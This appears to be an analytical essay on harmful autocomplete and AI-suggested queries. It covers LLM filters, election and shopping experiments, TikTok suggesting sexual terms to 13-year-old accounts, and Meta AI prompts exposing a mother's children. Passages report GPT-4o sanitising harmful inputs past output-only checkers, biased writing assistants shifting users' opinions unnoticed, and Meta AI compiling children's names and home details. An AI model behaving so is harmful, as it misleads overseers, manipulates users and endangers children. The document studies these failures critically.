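### Language models as filters

Language models now write many suggestions, and developers also use models to check them. *Personalized Query Auto-Completion for Long and Short-Term Interests with Adaptive Detoxification Generation* (2025) describes the standard industry method as a separate model that filters completions after they are generated, which adds a delay on every keystroke. The paper's method avoids this delay by moving the checking into training. A model called the "Detoxification Expert", trained on hundreds of millions of log entries and tens of thousands of hand-labelled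 examples, ranks the candidates while the generator is learning. The finished generator should then avoid toxic completions by itself.

Without a later check, nothing catches the generator's remaining mistakes, and adding a new rule could mean retraining the generator. A block list would cover urgent cases and take almost no time to run, so there's little reason to drop it along with the later check.

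Apple trained its safety classifier on queries that people had labelled according to its safety policy. The classifier also helps to train Apple's generator. After training on written examples alone, the generator produced at least one unsafe completion for 1.01% of prefixes, weighted by traffic. Further training that rewarded better lists reduced this to 0.65%. The reward combined six goals, including safety, relevance and expected engagement. A badly formatted list received no reward. Apple could easily have treated unsafe lists the same way, but they only lost points, which high scores on the other goals could partly offset.

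Apple tested the finished system on 10% of its live traffic. Users typed 5.44% fewer characters and accepted 3.46% more suggestions, but Yuan and colleagues report no safety figure from this test.

Apple's safety score also depends only on the list of completions, not on the prefix, so it has the weakness that Olteanu and colleagues described. "Alcohol delivery" is an ordinary search in an app store but would be a terrible suggestion after "i feel deep depression", and the score can't distinguish the two cases. The relevance score does take the prefix into account and might rank such a completion lower, but it measures whether the completion matches what the user wants, not whether it is safe.

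Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, describe the same weakness from inside Pinterest. They asked three language models to suggest further queries for exploring a topic. For a query about tall women that didn't mention weight, GPT-4o suggested "maintaining healthy weight". GPT-4 Turbo treated "food for short men" as a request for ways to grow taller. For "self-care practices for a transgender woman", it brought up hormone therapy, which the user hadn't asked about. Few of these suggestions would look offensive on their own, but they become insulting next to the user's query.

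The examples are hand-picked and come from models that companies had replaced by December 2026, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens now. Herlihy and colleagues add that users may never see such queries, though the queries can still influence what the site recommends.

Instructions meant to prevent harm can cause other problems. When the team told GPT-4o not to mention the user's personal characteristics, it turned "outfits for women 50+" into queries such as "classic wardrobe staples for timeless style", which were inoffensive but left out what the user asked for. In another test, the team asked for an upbeat caption for a photograph of used syringes, and GPT-4o wrote a cheerful line about keeping communities clean. A checker that read only the caption would approve it. Herlihy and colleagues call this "sanitization" and recommend checking the input and output together.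 They also recommend falling back on an older system without a generative model when a query is unsuitable.

Developers still use fixed rules alongside these models. *EAGER* (2026), a system that suggests shopping queries, uses a simple program during training to penalise misleading phrases such as "free item". It also requires most of a suggestion's words to appear in the product's title. These rules are crude, but staff can read them and know exactly what they will do.

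Developers can use a language model to find suggestions as well as to judge them. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of mental health chatbots, GPT-4o reads each answer and records whether it contains a follow-up offer. Under its instructions, "Would you like a longer version?" counts as an offer, but questions about the user's feelings don't. This method is useful for counting offers across thousands of conversations, but determining whether a particular offer was harmful would require a separate judgement that takes the user's message into account.

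### The tests a specification needs

Besides a list of banned categories, developers need a way to check whether their suggestions fall into those categories. The 2020 papers and the later failures suggest seven tests.

| Test | How to run it | A failure it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| The wording alone | Label the suggestion without any context | A plain insult or a call for violence |
| The wording with its prefix | Show labellers what the user typed, or the conversation so far | "Why do teens" leading to suicide |
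| What the suggestion leads to | Select it and check the results or the assistant's answer | "Did the holocaust happen" leading to a neo-Nazi site |
| Group swaps | Change only the name or group | Weight advice for tall women but not for tall men |
| Fresh news | Test an event's main search terms within hours, then daily | A filter that still treats the shooting of Donald Trump as hypothetical |
| Age of the user | Repeat the test from accounts with different stated ages | Sexual suggestions shown to a child |
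| Repeat tests after a fix | Try the same prefix, rewordings and other names, and test again after every update | A new insult taking the place of the one removed |

Each test also needs some harmless suggestions that the filter must not remove, such as "what is pond scum". Otherwise a system could pass by showing no suggestions. Staff should add a new harmless example whenever they find that the filter has removed a suggestion by mistake, just as they add bad queries to the block list.

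Labellers should judge suggestions about politicians by trying different names in the same wording. Hazen and colleagues warn that how offensive a person finds "X is corrupt" may depend on what they think of X. If a labeller accepts the phrase about one party's leader and rejects it about the other's, the classifier will learn that preference.

Neither 2020 paper discusses age much. Their categories describe what is wrong with a query, but a query about sex may be fine for an adult and wrong for a 12-year-old. Banning all such queries for younger users would also be wrong, because a 15-year-old may need information about contraception. The specification has to cover which suggestions change with age and what the system should do when the user's age is unknown.

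If a language model writes the suggestions, one run of each test isn't enough, because the model may write something different the next time. If it produces a harmful suggestion in 1% of attempts at a given prompt, a tester has a 1% chance of seeing one in a single attempt and about a 63% chance of seeing at least one in 100 attempts. The specification should state the number of attempts as well as the prompts.

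### What users want to know and control

Jhaver's 2026 study is one of the few to ask search users what they want from this process. In Information Matters, Jhaver reports on interviews with 20 regular search engine users, who broadly agreed that companies should remove clearly inappropriate completions, such as those that lead to illegal content. Many also wanted companies to deal with fake news and stereotypes about people's identity. They expected more of search engines in this respect than of social media.

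The participants were less certain about borderline completions. They wanted both accurate information and a range of viewpoints, but struggled to say how a company should balance the two. Most held the companies responsible for getting that balance right, though they also saw a role for lawmakers, website owners and users. These views come from twenty interviews, too few to estimate how common each opinion is.

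All of them thought search engines made the reporting tools too hard to find. They also wanted to be told what had happened to their reports and why. A company that already reviews each report could do this with a short message. It would also help the company, because people who never hear back have little reason to report another bad completion.

Participants also wanted to see the source behind each suggestion. A search engine could label a completion from a query log "many people searched for this recently", which would help readers who might otherwise take it as a fact. Hazen and colleagues explain that companies keep their filters secret so that hostile users can't work out how to get around them. That justifies hiding the exact rules and thresholds, but a short label would reveal little about the filters. If a language model wrote the suggestion, the label could disclose that and whether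 the model drew on the user's conversation, a photo or someone else's post.

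## Experiments on whether suggestions change what people choose

Audits and filter tests measure which suggestions users are shown, but not whether users select them or are influenced by them. Researchers inside and outside the search companies have published some figures on how often users select suggestions. Most of the evidence that suggestions influence users comes from experiments on mock elections, online shopping and essay writing.

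### How often people select suggestions

People select a suggestion in a sizeable minority of searches, though the rate depends on the product. Epstein (2023), in *America's Digital Shield*, cites a 2020 estimate of about 23%. In *A Novel Combined Term Suggestion Service for Domain-Specific Digital Libraries* (2011), users used a suggestion in at most one in seven searches.

In *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion*, Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues (2014) analyzed about 1.6 million Bing queries from the first week of February 2014. They worked for Microsoft and reported only ratios, keeping the absolute rates secret. People selected the second completion less than 40% as often as the first. They most often selected a completion after typing about half of the query, and more than half of all selections came at the end of a word.

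People may choose the first completion so often because it is usually the best one, or because they favour whatever is at the top. Hofmann, Mitra and colleagues separated these explanations in their 2014 paper, *An Eye-tracking Study of User Interactions with Query Auto Completion*. They gave 25 people 14 questions, such as the height of Machu Picchu, and tracked their eyes as they searched for the answers. The server shuffled the completions at random for about half of the searches. Participants selected the top completion in 16.9% of the searches with a shuffled list and 16.3% of those with the normal list. No participant noticed a difference between the two.

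Each of those percentages represents only about 27 selections, too few to rule out a difference of several points. But the result is consistent with the eye-tracking data. With the normal list, participants looked at the first completion for about half a second on average and at the last for 0.02 seconds, and shuffling barely changed the time they spent on the first. A harmful completion in first place will therefore attract some selections because of its position, and a developer who has doubts about a completion could move it down so that fewer people choose it.

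Neither study shows whether completions divert people from what they originally wanted to find. Mitra and colleagues assumed that people submitted the query they had meant to enter. Under that assumption, someone who came to check a bridge toll but selected "cracks" out of alarm would be counted as having meant to search for cracks. Hofmann and colleagues set the questions themselves, so participants had little reason to search for anything else.

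### The search suggestion effect

In June 2016, a YouTube video accused Google of hiding unflattering completions about Hillary Clinton, then running for president against Donald Trump. Screenshots from that August show Yahoo completing "hillary clinton is" with ten negative phrases and Google offering only "winning" and "awesome". Google denied favouring any candidate and cited its rule against disparaging completions of people's names.

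Robert Epstein, a psychologist at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology, and four colleagues ran five experiments to find out what would happen if a search engine removed negative completions for only one candidate. The participants were American voters recruited through Mechanical Turk. Epstein attached the paper to testimony before a US Senate subcommittee in December 2023, and *Computers in Human Behavior* published it in 2024.

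Early experiments measured which suggestions people clicked. In one from 2016, 609 people saw lists of four suggestions for the vice-presidential candidates Tim Kaine and Mike Pence. One list for each candidate included the word "scandal", as in "Tim Kaine scandal", and the other had "office" in the same place. Participants had to select a suggestion from each list or type their own. The "scandal" suggestions drew 41.6% of the clicks on their lists, 5.8 times as many as the "office" ones. Liberals selected "Pence scandal" 53.7% of the time and "Kaine scandal" 22.4% of the time.

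Epstein and colleagues then repeated the test with 1,126 people and put "scandal" in a random position. It drew 45.0% of the clicks, and more when it was higher in the list. They attribute its appeal to negativity bias, the tendency of bad things to attract more attention than good ones. This is probably part of the reason, but the gap between "scandal" and "office" in these two experiments may also reflect a lack of interest in Tim Kaine's office.

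The fifth experiment, in September and October 2017, measured voting preferences. Its 340 participants knew little about Australian politics. They read roughly 140 words about each of two politicians, Tony Abbott and Julia Gillard, who had competed to be prime minister of Australia in 2010, and said whom they would vote for. Three of the four groups then saw one candidate's name in a mock search engine called Kadoodle, with four suggestions below it, and had to select one. The fourth group went straight to the search results.

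The suggestion determined the order of the 30 search results. A positive one put pages favouring the named candidate first, and a negative one put pages favouring the opponent first. Participants could read for up to 15 minutes before answering the voting questions again. An earlier report, *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)* (Epstein, Mohr and Martinez, 2018), gives results for the same design with 661 people.

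| Suggestions shown | Shift in votes, 340 people | Shift in votes, 661 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 37.1% |
| Four positive | 48.9% | 35.6% |
| Three positive, one negative | −7.5% | 1.8% |
| Four negative | −40.5% | −43.4% |

The shift is the percentage change in the number of people who would vote for the candidate named in the search box. For the group without suggestions, it is the change for the candidate the search results favoured. If 50 of 100 people supported a candidate beforehand, a shift of 39.6% would raise that number to about 70.

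The search results did most of the persuading. People who saw no suggestions moved about as far as people who saw four positive ones, because both groups read the same pages in the same order. The suggestions mattered in the mixed group, where 45.2% of participants selected the single negative one and got the opposite results. Suppose those people moved as far as the all-negative group and the others moved as far as the all-positive group. The mixed group's shift would then be roughly

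0.548 × 48.9% − 0.452 × 40.5% ≈ 8%.

The actual figure was −7.5%, but with only 84 people in the group, the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the words of a suggestion change anyone's vote by themselves, though it gives good evidence that one negative suggestion can redirect nearly half of the people who have to choose from a list.

The paper says that manipulating suggestions could turn an even split among undecided voters into more than 90 to 10. That figure comes from adding 39.6% and 48.9%, the shifts for the groups with no suggestions and with four positive ones. But these are two measurements of nearly the same thing, so adding them makes no sense. Even in the group that moved furthest, an even split would have become about 74 to 26. The 2018 report more sensibly added the shifts from all-positive and all-negative lists, but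 no participant saw both.

### From a mock search engine to an election

Kadoodle differed from a real search engine in ways that probably made the effect larger. Participants in the voting experiment had to select a suggestion, whereas people usually type their own query. Epstein and colleagues note that real suggestions typically stay on the screen for a fraction of a second, while their participants had to study the list. The researchers also decided where each suggestion led, but on a real search engine, someone who looks up a candidate's scandal may find articles that clear the candidate.

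Using Australian candidates made it easy to find undecided voters, but these voters knew almost nothing they could weigh against the search results. Epstein and colleagues reply that campaigns try to reach undecided voters, and that in earlier experiments biased search results also shifted the preferences of people who knew the candidates. They accept that the preferences of people who know less tend to shift more.

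Participants also answered the final questions immediately after reading, so the experiment can't show whether the shift would have lasted until an election. Epstein and colleagues argue that real voters might see similarly biased suggestions hundreds of times over several months, which would strengthen the effect. Epstein, Newland and Tang later found in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produced larger shifts. This partly answers the objection, but those experiments also used simulated platforms, and voters in a real campaign would hear from the other side between searches.

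Epstein and colleagues estimate that biased search suggestions and results together might have shifted between 1.48 million and 2 million votes to Clinton in 2016. In Senate testimony, Epstein stated as fact that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million. The experiments can't support either figure, because they don't show how many undecided voters saw one-sided completions, selected them and then read one-sided results.

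The screenshots of Clinton's completions don't establish favouritism, because a rule against insulting anyone by name would have hidden the same phrases. Epstein and colleagues object that Google breaks this rule, citing its July 2020 suggestion "trumpisanidiot", but a word filter can easily miss an insult written without spaces. The search marketing firm iPullRank adds, in *Dr. Epstein, You Don’t Understand How Search Engines Work*, that Bing powered Yahoo, so the two weren't separate points of comparison. The experiments also don't show what happens when a list leaves out a candidate's name entirely, as Google's did with Trump's in July 2024.

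In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018) replicated the effect of biased search results in three further experiments with 3,600 people from 39 countries, finding a 39.0% shift in voting preferences. Epstein also wrote on ProMarket that at least two other research groups had replicated it. These replications tested the order of search results, so they support only half of the argument about suggestions. Researchers could test the other half by letting people type freely, showing them the real results for their searches, and asking about their vote again a few weeks later.

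### Suggested searches on a shopping app

Companies can run long experiments on their own users. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Platform Information Provision and Consumer Search*, followed 505,485 shoppers on one of China's largest shopping apps from March to December 2021. When someone searched for a general term such as "dress", the app offered pictures labelled with narrower searches, such as "halterneck". The company randomly assigned half of its users to see these suggestions, which are more like related searches than completions.

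On a shopper's first day in the experiment, the tool increased searches for the suggested terms by 495%, from about one per 100 shoppers to about six. Orders and spending did not measurably change that day.

Over 24 weeks, however, shoppers with the tool placed 1.6% more orders and spent 3.2% more, or about 62 yuan each. They didn't look at more products, but they gave higher ratings and returned fewer purchases. The suggestions seem to have helped them find things they liked.

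The tool also changed which products people bought. Spending on the ten best sellers in each category hardly changed, while spending on products ranked below 10,000th rose by 6.0%. Only 15.9% of the products in the narrower results had also appeared in the general ones, so accepting a suggestion showed shoppers a largely different set of products. *Recommending What to Search*, a study of a food delivery app in Asia, similarly found that suggested searches raised purchases by 1% to 2% over 30 days and broadened the range of items people bought.

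Fang and colleagues think the effect took time because shoppers were learning to search better. People with the tool began typing longer queries and using its words in their own searches. About 55 of the extra 62 yuan came from searches for which the tool offered no suggestions. A company that counted only purchases following a click on a suggestion would have missed almost nine-tenths of the gain.

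A company that stopped the test after a week would also have missed the effect, though this may be partly for statistical reasons. Orders were already 1.1% higher in the first week, fairly close to the final 1.6%, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect, so a small, steady effect on orders would fit the data about as well as a growing one. The results for spending became statistically clear only after four weeks.

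Short tests can also overstate the effect of changing suggestions. Lei, Chen and Sen (2024), in *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, studied a Chinese information app that took some of its completions from a leading search engine. For 108 days in 2021, the app withheld the search engine's completions from a random half of 2.3 million users. Those users selected completions 4.6% less often and pressed the search button 5.7% more often, so some of them evidently typed their queries when the list got worse. The drop in selections was 8% to 9% in the first three weeks but only about 4% by the end. Lei and colleagues think the app's own completions improved as it gathered more searches.

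These delays matter for harmful suggestions because companies often judge a suggestion by whether people click on it. Someone looking up why teenagers sleep late might ignore the suggestion "why do teens commit suicide", then search for it a week later. The company would log that search as unprompted. Shopping studies can't measure how often this happens, but a search company could, by withholding the completion from a random group of users for a month.

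### Writing assistants that favour one side

Some email programs and word processors complete sentences as people write. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell University tested whether such completions can change the writer's opinions, using an assistant they had set up to favour one side of an issue. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty, standardised testing in education and whether felons should be allowed to vote.

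A survey after the writing task showed that participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and didn't notice the bias or the change in their own views.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that telling participants about the bias, some before they wrote and others afterwards, did not prevent the shift in their attitudes. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments for the same side.

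The researchers' explanation is that people write the biased view themselves, which can change what they believe. This can't be the whole explanation, because Particle.news reports that people's views shifted even when they did not accept the suggested text. Perhaps reading an argument while working out one's own is enough.

An earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch, also at Cornell, had a similar result. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant was biased toward one side were twice as likely to argue for that side as those who wrote without an assistant. They were also more likely to say they held that view.

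The half-point shift is a poor guide to how search completions affect people's opinions. A writing assistant repeatedly supplies arguments in the writer's own voice while the writer is trying to take a position, whereas a search completion is a few words long and doesn't commit the user to anything, and most of the persuading happens on the pages it leads to. The shift may be more relevant to suggested prompts that contain a claim, since the user sends those as their own words. The failed warnings are also a reason to test any label on search suggestions before relying on it.

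### Harm from a dangerous suggestion

None of these experiments measured whether a dangerous suggestion hurt anyone. Researchers can't ethically show random people a completion about a suicide method to see whether they harm themselves.

When a company introduces a broad filter on suggestions whose benefits are uncertain, it could switch the filter on for a random half of users first. It could then compare how many people in each half type the hidden queries themselves, open harmful pages or look for help. It should still remove plainly dangerous suggestions for everybody at once.

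Serious harm would be much harder to detect than a change in searches, because it is rare. Suppose a suggestion raised the number of people who hurt themselves during the test from 2 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, the company would need about 1.2 million people in each group. The experiment by Lei and colleagues was about that size, but the shopping experiment had a quarter of a million people in each group. The company would also need to know who had been hurt, which search records can't reliably show.

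Harm to reputation would be easier to study. The German judges in R.S.'s case disagreed about what people conclude when they see "fraud" beside a name. Epstein's experiment doesn't answer this, because its participants read the search results before they gave their final opinions. A researcher could test it cheaply, without harming anyone, by showing people an invented name with or without the accusing completion and asking whether they would do business with that person.

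An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. A completion about self-harm might do nothing to almost everyone who sees it and still be dangerous to someone in a crisis. Children may react differently from adults, but Epstein's participants were old enough to vote, and Fang and colleagues only compared shoppers under 35 with older ones.

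## TikTok's sexual search suggestions to accounts of 13-year-olds

In October 2025 the campaign group Global Witness reported that TikTok had offered sexual search terms to new British accounts with a stated age of 13 before the researchers typed anything. The group had warned TikTok about the problem that spring, and TikTok said it took immediate action, but the suggestions appeared again in the summer. The tests covered only seven accounts, but they remain the clearest published evidence on search terms suggested to minors before they type.

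### Seven new accounts

Global Witness usually investigates how technology companies affect human rights, democracy and the climate. Its researchers came across the suggestions in April 2025 while working on something else, according to the BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*.

The researchers opened seven TikTok accounts on factory-reset phones with no search history, according to Nicolaci da Costa's CNN article *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says*. They gave false dates of birth that set each user's age at 13, the youngest TikTok allows, and TikTok did not ask for proof. They also switched on Restricted Mode, which TikTok says limits "sexually suggestive content", among other things.

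CNN reports seven accounts across tests before and after 25 July 2025, while the BBC mentions only four, from late July and early August. The earlier round therefore probably had three accounts and the later one four. New British duties to protect children online took effect on 25 July, so the second round also checked whether TikTok's suggestions had become safe by then.

Sexual suggestions appeared on three of the seven accounts the first time the researcher tapped the search bar. The researcher reached pornography on all seven after what Global Witness called "a small number of clicks". On one account this took two taps, one on the search bar and one on a suggestion, according to The Christian Institute's *TikTok blasted for suggesting hardcore porn to 13-year-olds*.

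The suggestions appeared under the heading "You may like". Some were about revealing clothes, and others were barely disguised requests for pornography, including one that spelled "porn" as "pawn". They led to videos that ranged from women exposing themselves in public to explicit films of sex.

The users who posted the most explicit videos had disguised them to get past TikTok's moderation, for example by placing them inside innocent-looking material. This makes the search suggestions more important, because a child is unlikely to find a disguised video without knowing what to search for, and TikTok supplied the phrase. Deleting the videos would not have removed the suggested phrase, which could still have led children to new uploads.

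Unlike a search engine, which might have a reason to help adults find pornography, TikTok bans nudity and sexual activity for users of every age. A suggestion to search for pornography on TikTok can therefore lead only to videos that break its rules or are about something else. TikTok could have suppressed these suggestions for everyone without hiding anything it allows.

### Where the suggestions could have come from

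TikTok made these suggestions before the user had typed anything, and the accounts had no search history. It therefore can't defend them as Google can defend a completion, by saying that the user had already begun to ask the question. The Christian Institute, a campaign group that quotes the Global Witness report, says there was no watch history either. TikTok did know the user's stated age, country and language, and that Restricted Mode was on. The age and the setting were both reasons to show less sexual material.

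TikTok didn't explain in its replies how it chose the terms, so every account of their origin is an inference. The most likely source is general popularity, because a system with no data on a new user's interests has little else to rank by. "Pawn" also looks like a spelling that people type to get around a filter.

TikTok does filter typed searches. The New World's *Porn, drugs, self-harm, eating disorders* reports that when investigators searched for "sex" and "pornography" in May 2026 from the account of an invented 13-year-old, TikTok replied that no such content existed. If it had similar blocks in 2025, people looking for pornography would have switched to other spellings, and the query log would have filled with searches that the filter didn't recognise. A child who typed the obvious word would have got a warning, even though TikTok was suggesting phrases that worked to children who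 had typed nothing.

TikTok may also rank terms by what people of the same age or in the same area search for. In another test, in May 2026, it labelled a suggestion "Others have searched for". That points to other people's searches as one source, but not to who those people were. If they were mostly 13-year-olds, the list would reflect real curiosity among children of that age, but that would still be a poor reason to offer them pornography.

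The video on the screen is a third possible source of the suggestions. TikTok attaches search phrases to videos, and a new user with almost no watch history may still have a video playing when they tap the search bar. Researchers could check this by recording which video is playing and repeating the test with a different one.

Someone may also have planted the phrases, as companies have done on Google. People who post pornography for profit would have a motive, but Global Witness's findings neither support this nor rule it out.

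Another possible explanation is that TikTok's software, which estimates users' ages from signals such as their behaviour, identified the tester as an adult. But the software would have had very little data when a researcher first opened the search bar, and a cautious system would keep treating the user as 13 until it had good evidence otherwise.

The researchers also found other TikTok users complaining about getting sexual search suggestions, including one who asked "what's wrong with this app?" These complaints make it less likely that something peculiar to the test phones caused the suggestions, although the users' ages and past searches are unknown.

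### How much seven accounts can show

TikTok told The New World that the publication's experiment "was designed to reach a predetermined conclusion" and did not represent what teenagers typically see. This criticism is partly fair for that test, because adults used slang terms to search for pornography and followed instructions in the comments.

That objection has less force against Global Witness. On three of its seven accounts, sexual terms appeared at once, when the researcher had only opened the search bar. All seven accounts reached pornography, but partly because the researchers chose to tap sexual suggestions and keep going, which many children would not have done. The first finding is therefore stronger, though it covers fewer accounts.

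Three out of seven is 43%, but with so few accounts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 82%. The result is unsuitable for estimating how many British 13-year-olds saw such suggestions, but it is good evidence that the fault was not very rare. If TikTok showed sexual terms to 1 in 100 new accounts on first opening, the chance of seeing them on at least three out of seven would be about 1 in 29,000.

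Both calculations assume that the accounts were independent, but they may not have been, because a phrase that was popular for one afternoon could have reached several phones. The suggestions appeared again in the second round, which makes a single short episode a less likely explanation, though there could have been two.

The published reports on the tests don't mention a comparison group. Global Witness could have used similar phones to open more accounts, some with a stated age of 25 and others with a stated age of 13 but without Restricted Mode. If all the lists of suggested searches had looked alike, TikTok was probably ignoring both age and Restricted Mode, and it would need to apply a filter that it may already have elsewhere. If the adults' lists had been far more explicit, TikTok had a filter for children that let sexual terms through, and it would need a better one.

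Like other audits, the tests showed which searches TikTok suggested but not how often real users select them, because the researchers did the tapping themselves. TikTok must have records of how many accounts with a stated age of 13 were shown each phrase and how many selected it, but it gave no such figures in its replies to the BBC and CNN.

### Two rounds of fixes

After the second warning, TikTok said it had removed videos that broke its rules and had launched "improvements to our search suggestion feature", but it did not say what the improvements were. According to The Christian Institute, TikTok acted on more than 90 items and removed some of the suggestions.

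TikTok also hasn't explained what it changed after the first warning in April. It more likely removed the videos and phrases it knew about, and other phrases took their place, since companies have often fixed autocomplete suggestions this way. But the first fix may have covered the whole feature and then failed.

TikTok told both news organisations that it has more than 50 features for protecting teenagers and removes nine in ten rule-breaking videos before anyone views them. It gave The New World a figure of more than 99% in 2026. These percentages cover videos, not search suggestions. They also probably overstate TikTok's success, since the company can only count the violations it finds and may miss well-disguised videos.

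A much simpler remedy for new accounts is for staff to approve the entire list of suggested searches in advance, because suggestions shown before a new user types anything don't depend on that user's history. A few hundred searches about football, recipes and pets, updated every morning, would be enough. TikTok could also leave the space blank for younger users, who could still type their own searches. Approval in advance becomes harder once an account's history shapes its suggestions, but that doesn't excuse harmful suggestions in the first list a child sees.

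Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on untouched accounts since October 2025, so it is unclear whether the second fix worked. TikTok's handling of dangerous typed searches a year later is not encouraging. The Spanish non-profit Maldita.es found 1,183 videos of child sexual abuse on the platform, with more than 48 million views in total (Bellio, 2026, *Child Safety Enters Election Debate in Spain as TikTok Faces Scrutiny*). A Spanish prosecutor asked a Madrid court to investigate on 13 November 2026.

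Maldita.es' *TikTok modifica sus filtros de búsqueda a nivel mundial* (2026) reports that TikTok restricted at least two of the search terms involved after the investigation came out, first only in Spain, then elsewhere after Maldita.es pointed out that they still worked in other countries. Maldita.es also gave TikTok a list of 26 terms. Maldita.es' *Le entregamos a TikTok 26 términos de búsqueda vinculados al abuso sexual* (2026) reports that TikTok had restricted 27% of them almost a month later.

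People typed these searches, so the figure doesn't measure suggestions. Some coded terms also have innocent meanings, which could make TikTok reluctant to block every search for them. But TikTok could still exclude them from its suggestions, and a list from outside investigators would be a good place to start.

### Self-harm and eating disorders

The campaign group People vs Big Tech ran a related test between 29 and 31 May 2026, again using four new British accounts with a stated age of 13, factory-reset phones and Restricted Mode. The group's *TikTok's parental controls fail to protect children* lists every search in order. On two accounts, the searches began with hashtags about being thin and ended with a code word for anorexia. On the other two, they began with sadness and depression and moved on to self-harm, with some terms deliberately misspelled.

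One of the accounts that had searched for self-harm then received a suggestion for a "tutorial" on cutting, with "cuts" misspelled as in an earlier search. This was the suggestion that TikTok labelled "Others have searched for". It was not unprompted, since the account had already searched for the subject. That may make it more dangerous, because a child who types such a term may be in a crisis. TikTok could have offered a helpline instead of instructions.

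The other self-harm account had typed the same misspelling, but People vs Big Tech reports no such suggestion there. TikTok may have shown it only some of the time, or the tester may not have noticed it. One suggestion on one account proves that TikTok's filter could miss an obvious danger, but not how often it did. The group reports no harmful suggestions about eating disorders, though its two accounts saw videos promoting anorexia in the results of their first search.

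The test was also not entirely independent of the earlier one. Ava Lee, who spoke for Global Witness in 2025, was executive director of People vs Big Tech by the time the group announced the results in *TikTok parental controls fail to protect children* (2026). TikTok did not respond to the group's request for comment.

Most other recent tests looked at the feed, the videos TikTok chooses for each user. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, for example, created accounts posing as 13-year-old boys. Its *Protect Kids from Online Harm* says one received a video about suicide or self-harm within five minutes.

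| Test of accounts aged 13 | Accounts | What the researchers did | Where harmful material appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Witness, before 25 July 2025 | Probably 3 | Opened the search bar and followed suggestions | Untyped suggestions and the videos behind them |
| Global Witness, late July and early August 2025 | 4 | The same | The same |
| The New World, May 2026 | 1 | Watched the feed, then typed slang and symbols | Feed, comments and search results |
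| People vs Big Tech, May 2026 | 4 | Typed hashtags about weight, sadness and self-harm | Search results, and one suggestion after typed searches |
| Center for Countering Digital Harm | Not stated | Followed TikTok's recommendations | Feed |

There is less evidence about Instagram. The New World repeated its test there and found some borderline material but nothing as explicit as on TikTok. Maldita.es published a screenshot of Instagram blocking a coded search linked to child abuse, while TikTok returned a list of suspicious accounts for the same search. Both comparisons favour Instagram, but neither shows what it suggests to a 13-year-old before they type anything.

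### Regulators in 2026

Mark Stephens, a media lawyer quoted in Global Witness's report, called the findings "a clear breach" of Britain's Online Safety Act. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has not called them a breach, but on 16 July 2026 it opened a case, described in its *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with duties to protect children* (2026). TikTok replied that it met the British rules, according to an AFP report carried by The Express Tribune, *UK opens probe into TikTok's child safety measures* (2026).

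Ofcom's announcement doesn't mention search suggestions or Global Witness. It cites the regulator's own research on harmful content and on age checks, including concerns that software like TikTok's fails to recognise many children. Better age checks would protect a child who pretends to be 18, but they would have made no difference to the Global Witness accounts, which listed their users' age as 13. The investigation also covers whether TikTok's systems keep harmful material from children, so Ofcom could examine search suggestions. It promised an update in October 2026 but does not appear to have published a finding by early December.

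The European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok in July and November 2026 did not cover search suggestions either. The July finding was that TikTok let adults view minors' accounts (ABC News, *EU finds TikTok violates digital rule book*, 2026). On 6 November, the Commission objected that the more a user engages with videos on subjects such as sadness or body image, the more of them TikTok's feed recommends (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Breaking that cycle would not have helped the children Global Witness was imitating, because its accounts had not engaged with anything when the first sexual suggestions appeared.

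## Meta AI's suggested questions about a user's children

In September 2026, a mother in Utah complained about questions that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had suggested she ask its assistant, Meta AI. The questions appeared under a video of her singing in the car with one of her daughters. They contained no offensive words, and Meta said the answers drew only on information the user could already see. But together the answers described two young girls and where they lived, so the suggestions could put the children at risk when other people saw them.

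### What Kalie Robins saw

Kalie Robins posted the video on Instagram around the start of September, and it also appeared on Facebook. According to *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the daughter's face was visible but Robins hadn't said her name. Robins said her earlier posts on the account didn't name her children either. When she returned to the Facebook copy, she found the suggested prompt "Who's the child passenger?" below it.

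Robins tapped it to see what would happen. The answer named the daughter in the video and her sister, who wasn't in it. Harrison Dupré reports that the assistant seemed to have combined Robins's Facebook page with other posts going back years, mostly by relatives such as the girls' grandparents.

Meta AI then offered more questions, including "What are Kalie's daughter's ages?", which led to a timeline based on "family birthday posts and birth announcements". One source was a post by the girls' grandmother that showed one of them as a newborn.

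Robins also saw a photo that she believed she had deleted years earlier, according to Tech Times UK's *'Are You F***ing Kidding Me?'* (2026). Another prompt was "Where does Kalie Robins live?" She tapped that too, and says the assistant connected old posts about places she had lived with newer information about her current home. The video had no location attached. Tech Times UK cites a Yahoo Tech report in which she said the answers included details that could lead someone to the children's school.

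Robins had only a few hundred followers at the time, according to Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026). Her video warning other parents drew more than 5.6 million views, a figure Tech Times UK takes from The Sun. If the prompts had stayed in place, the video could have led many strangers to them.

### What Meta confirmed

Meta told Yahoo Tech it had designed the feature to help people learn more about posts. It accepted that Robins should not have received these prompts and said it had fixed the issue. Marketplace quotes Meta as saying the feature had "missed the mark". These replies confirm the central complaint, but most of the details still depend on Robins's account and her screenshots.

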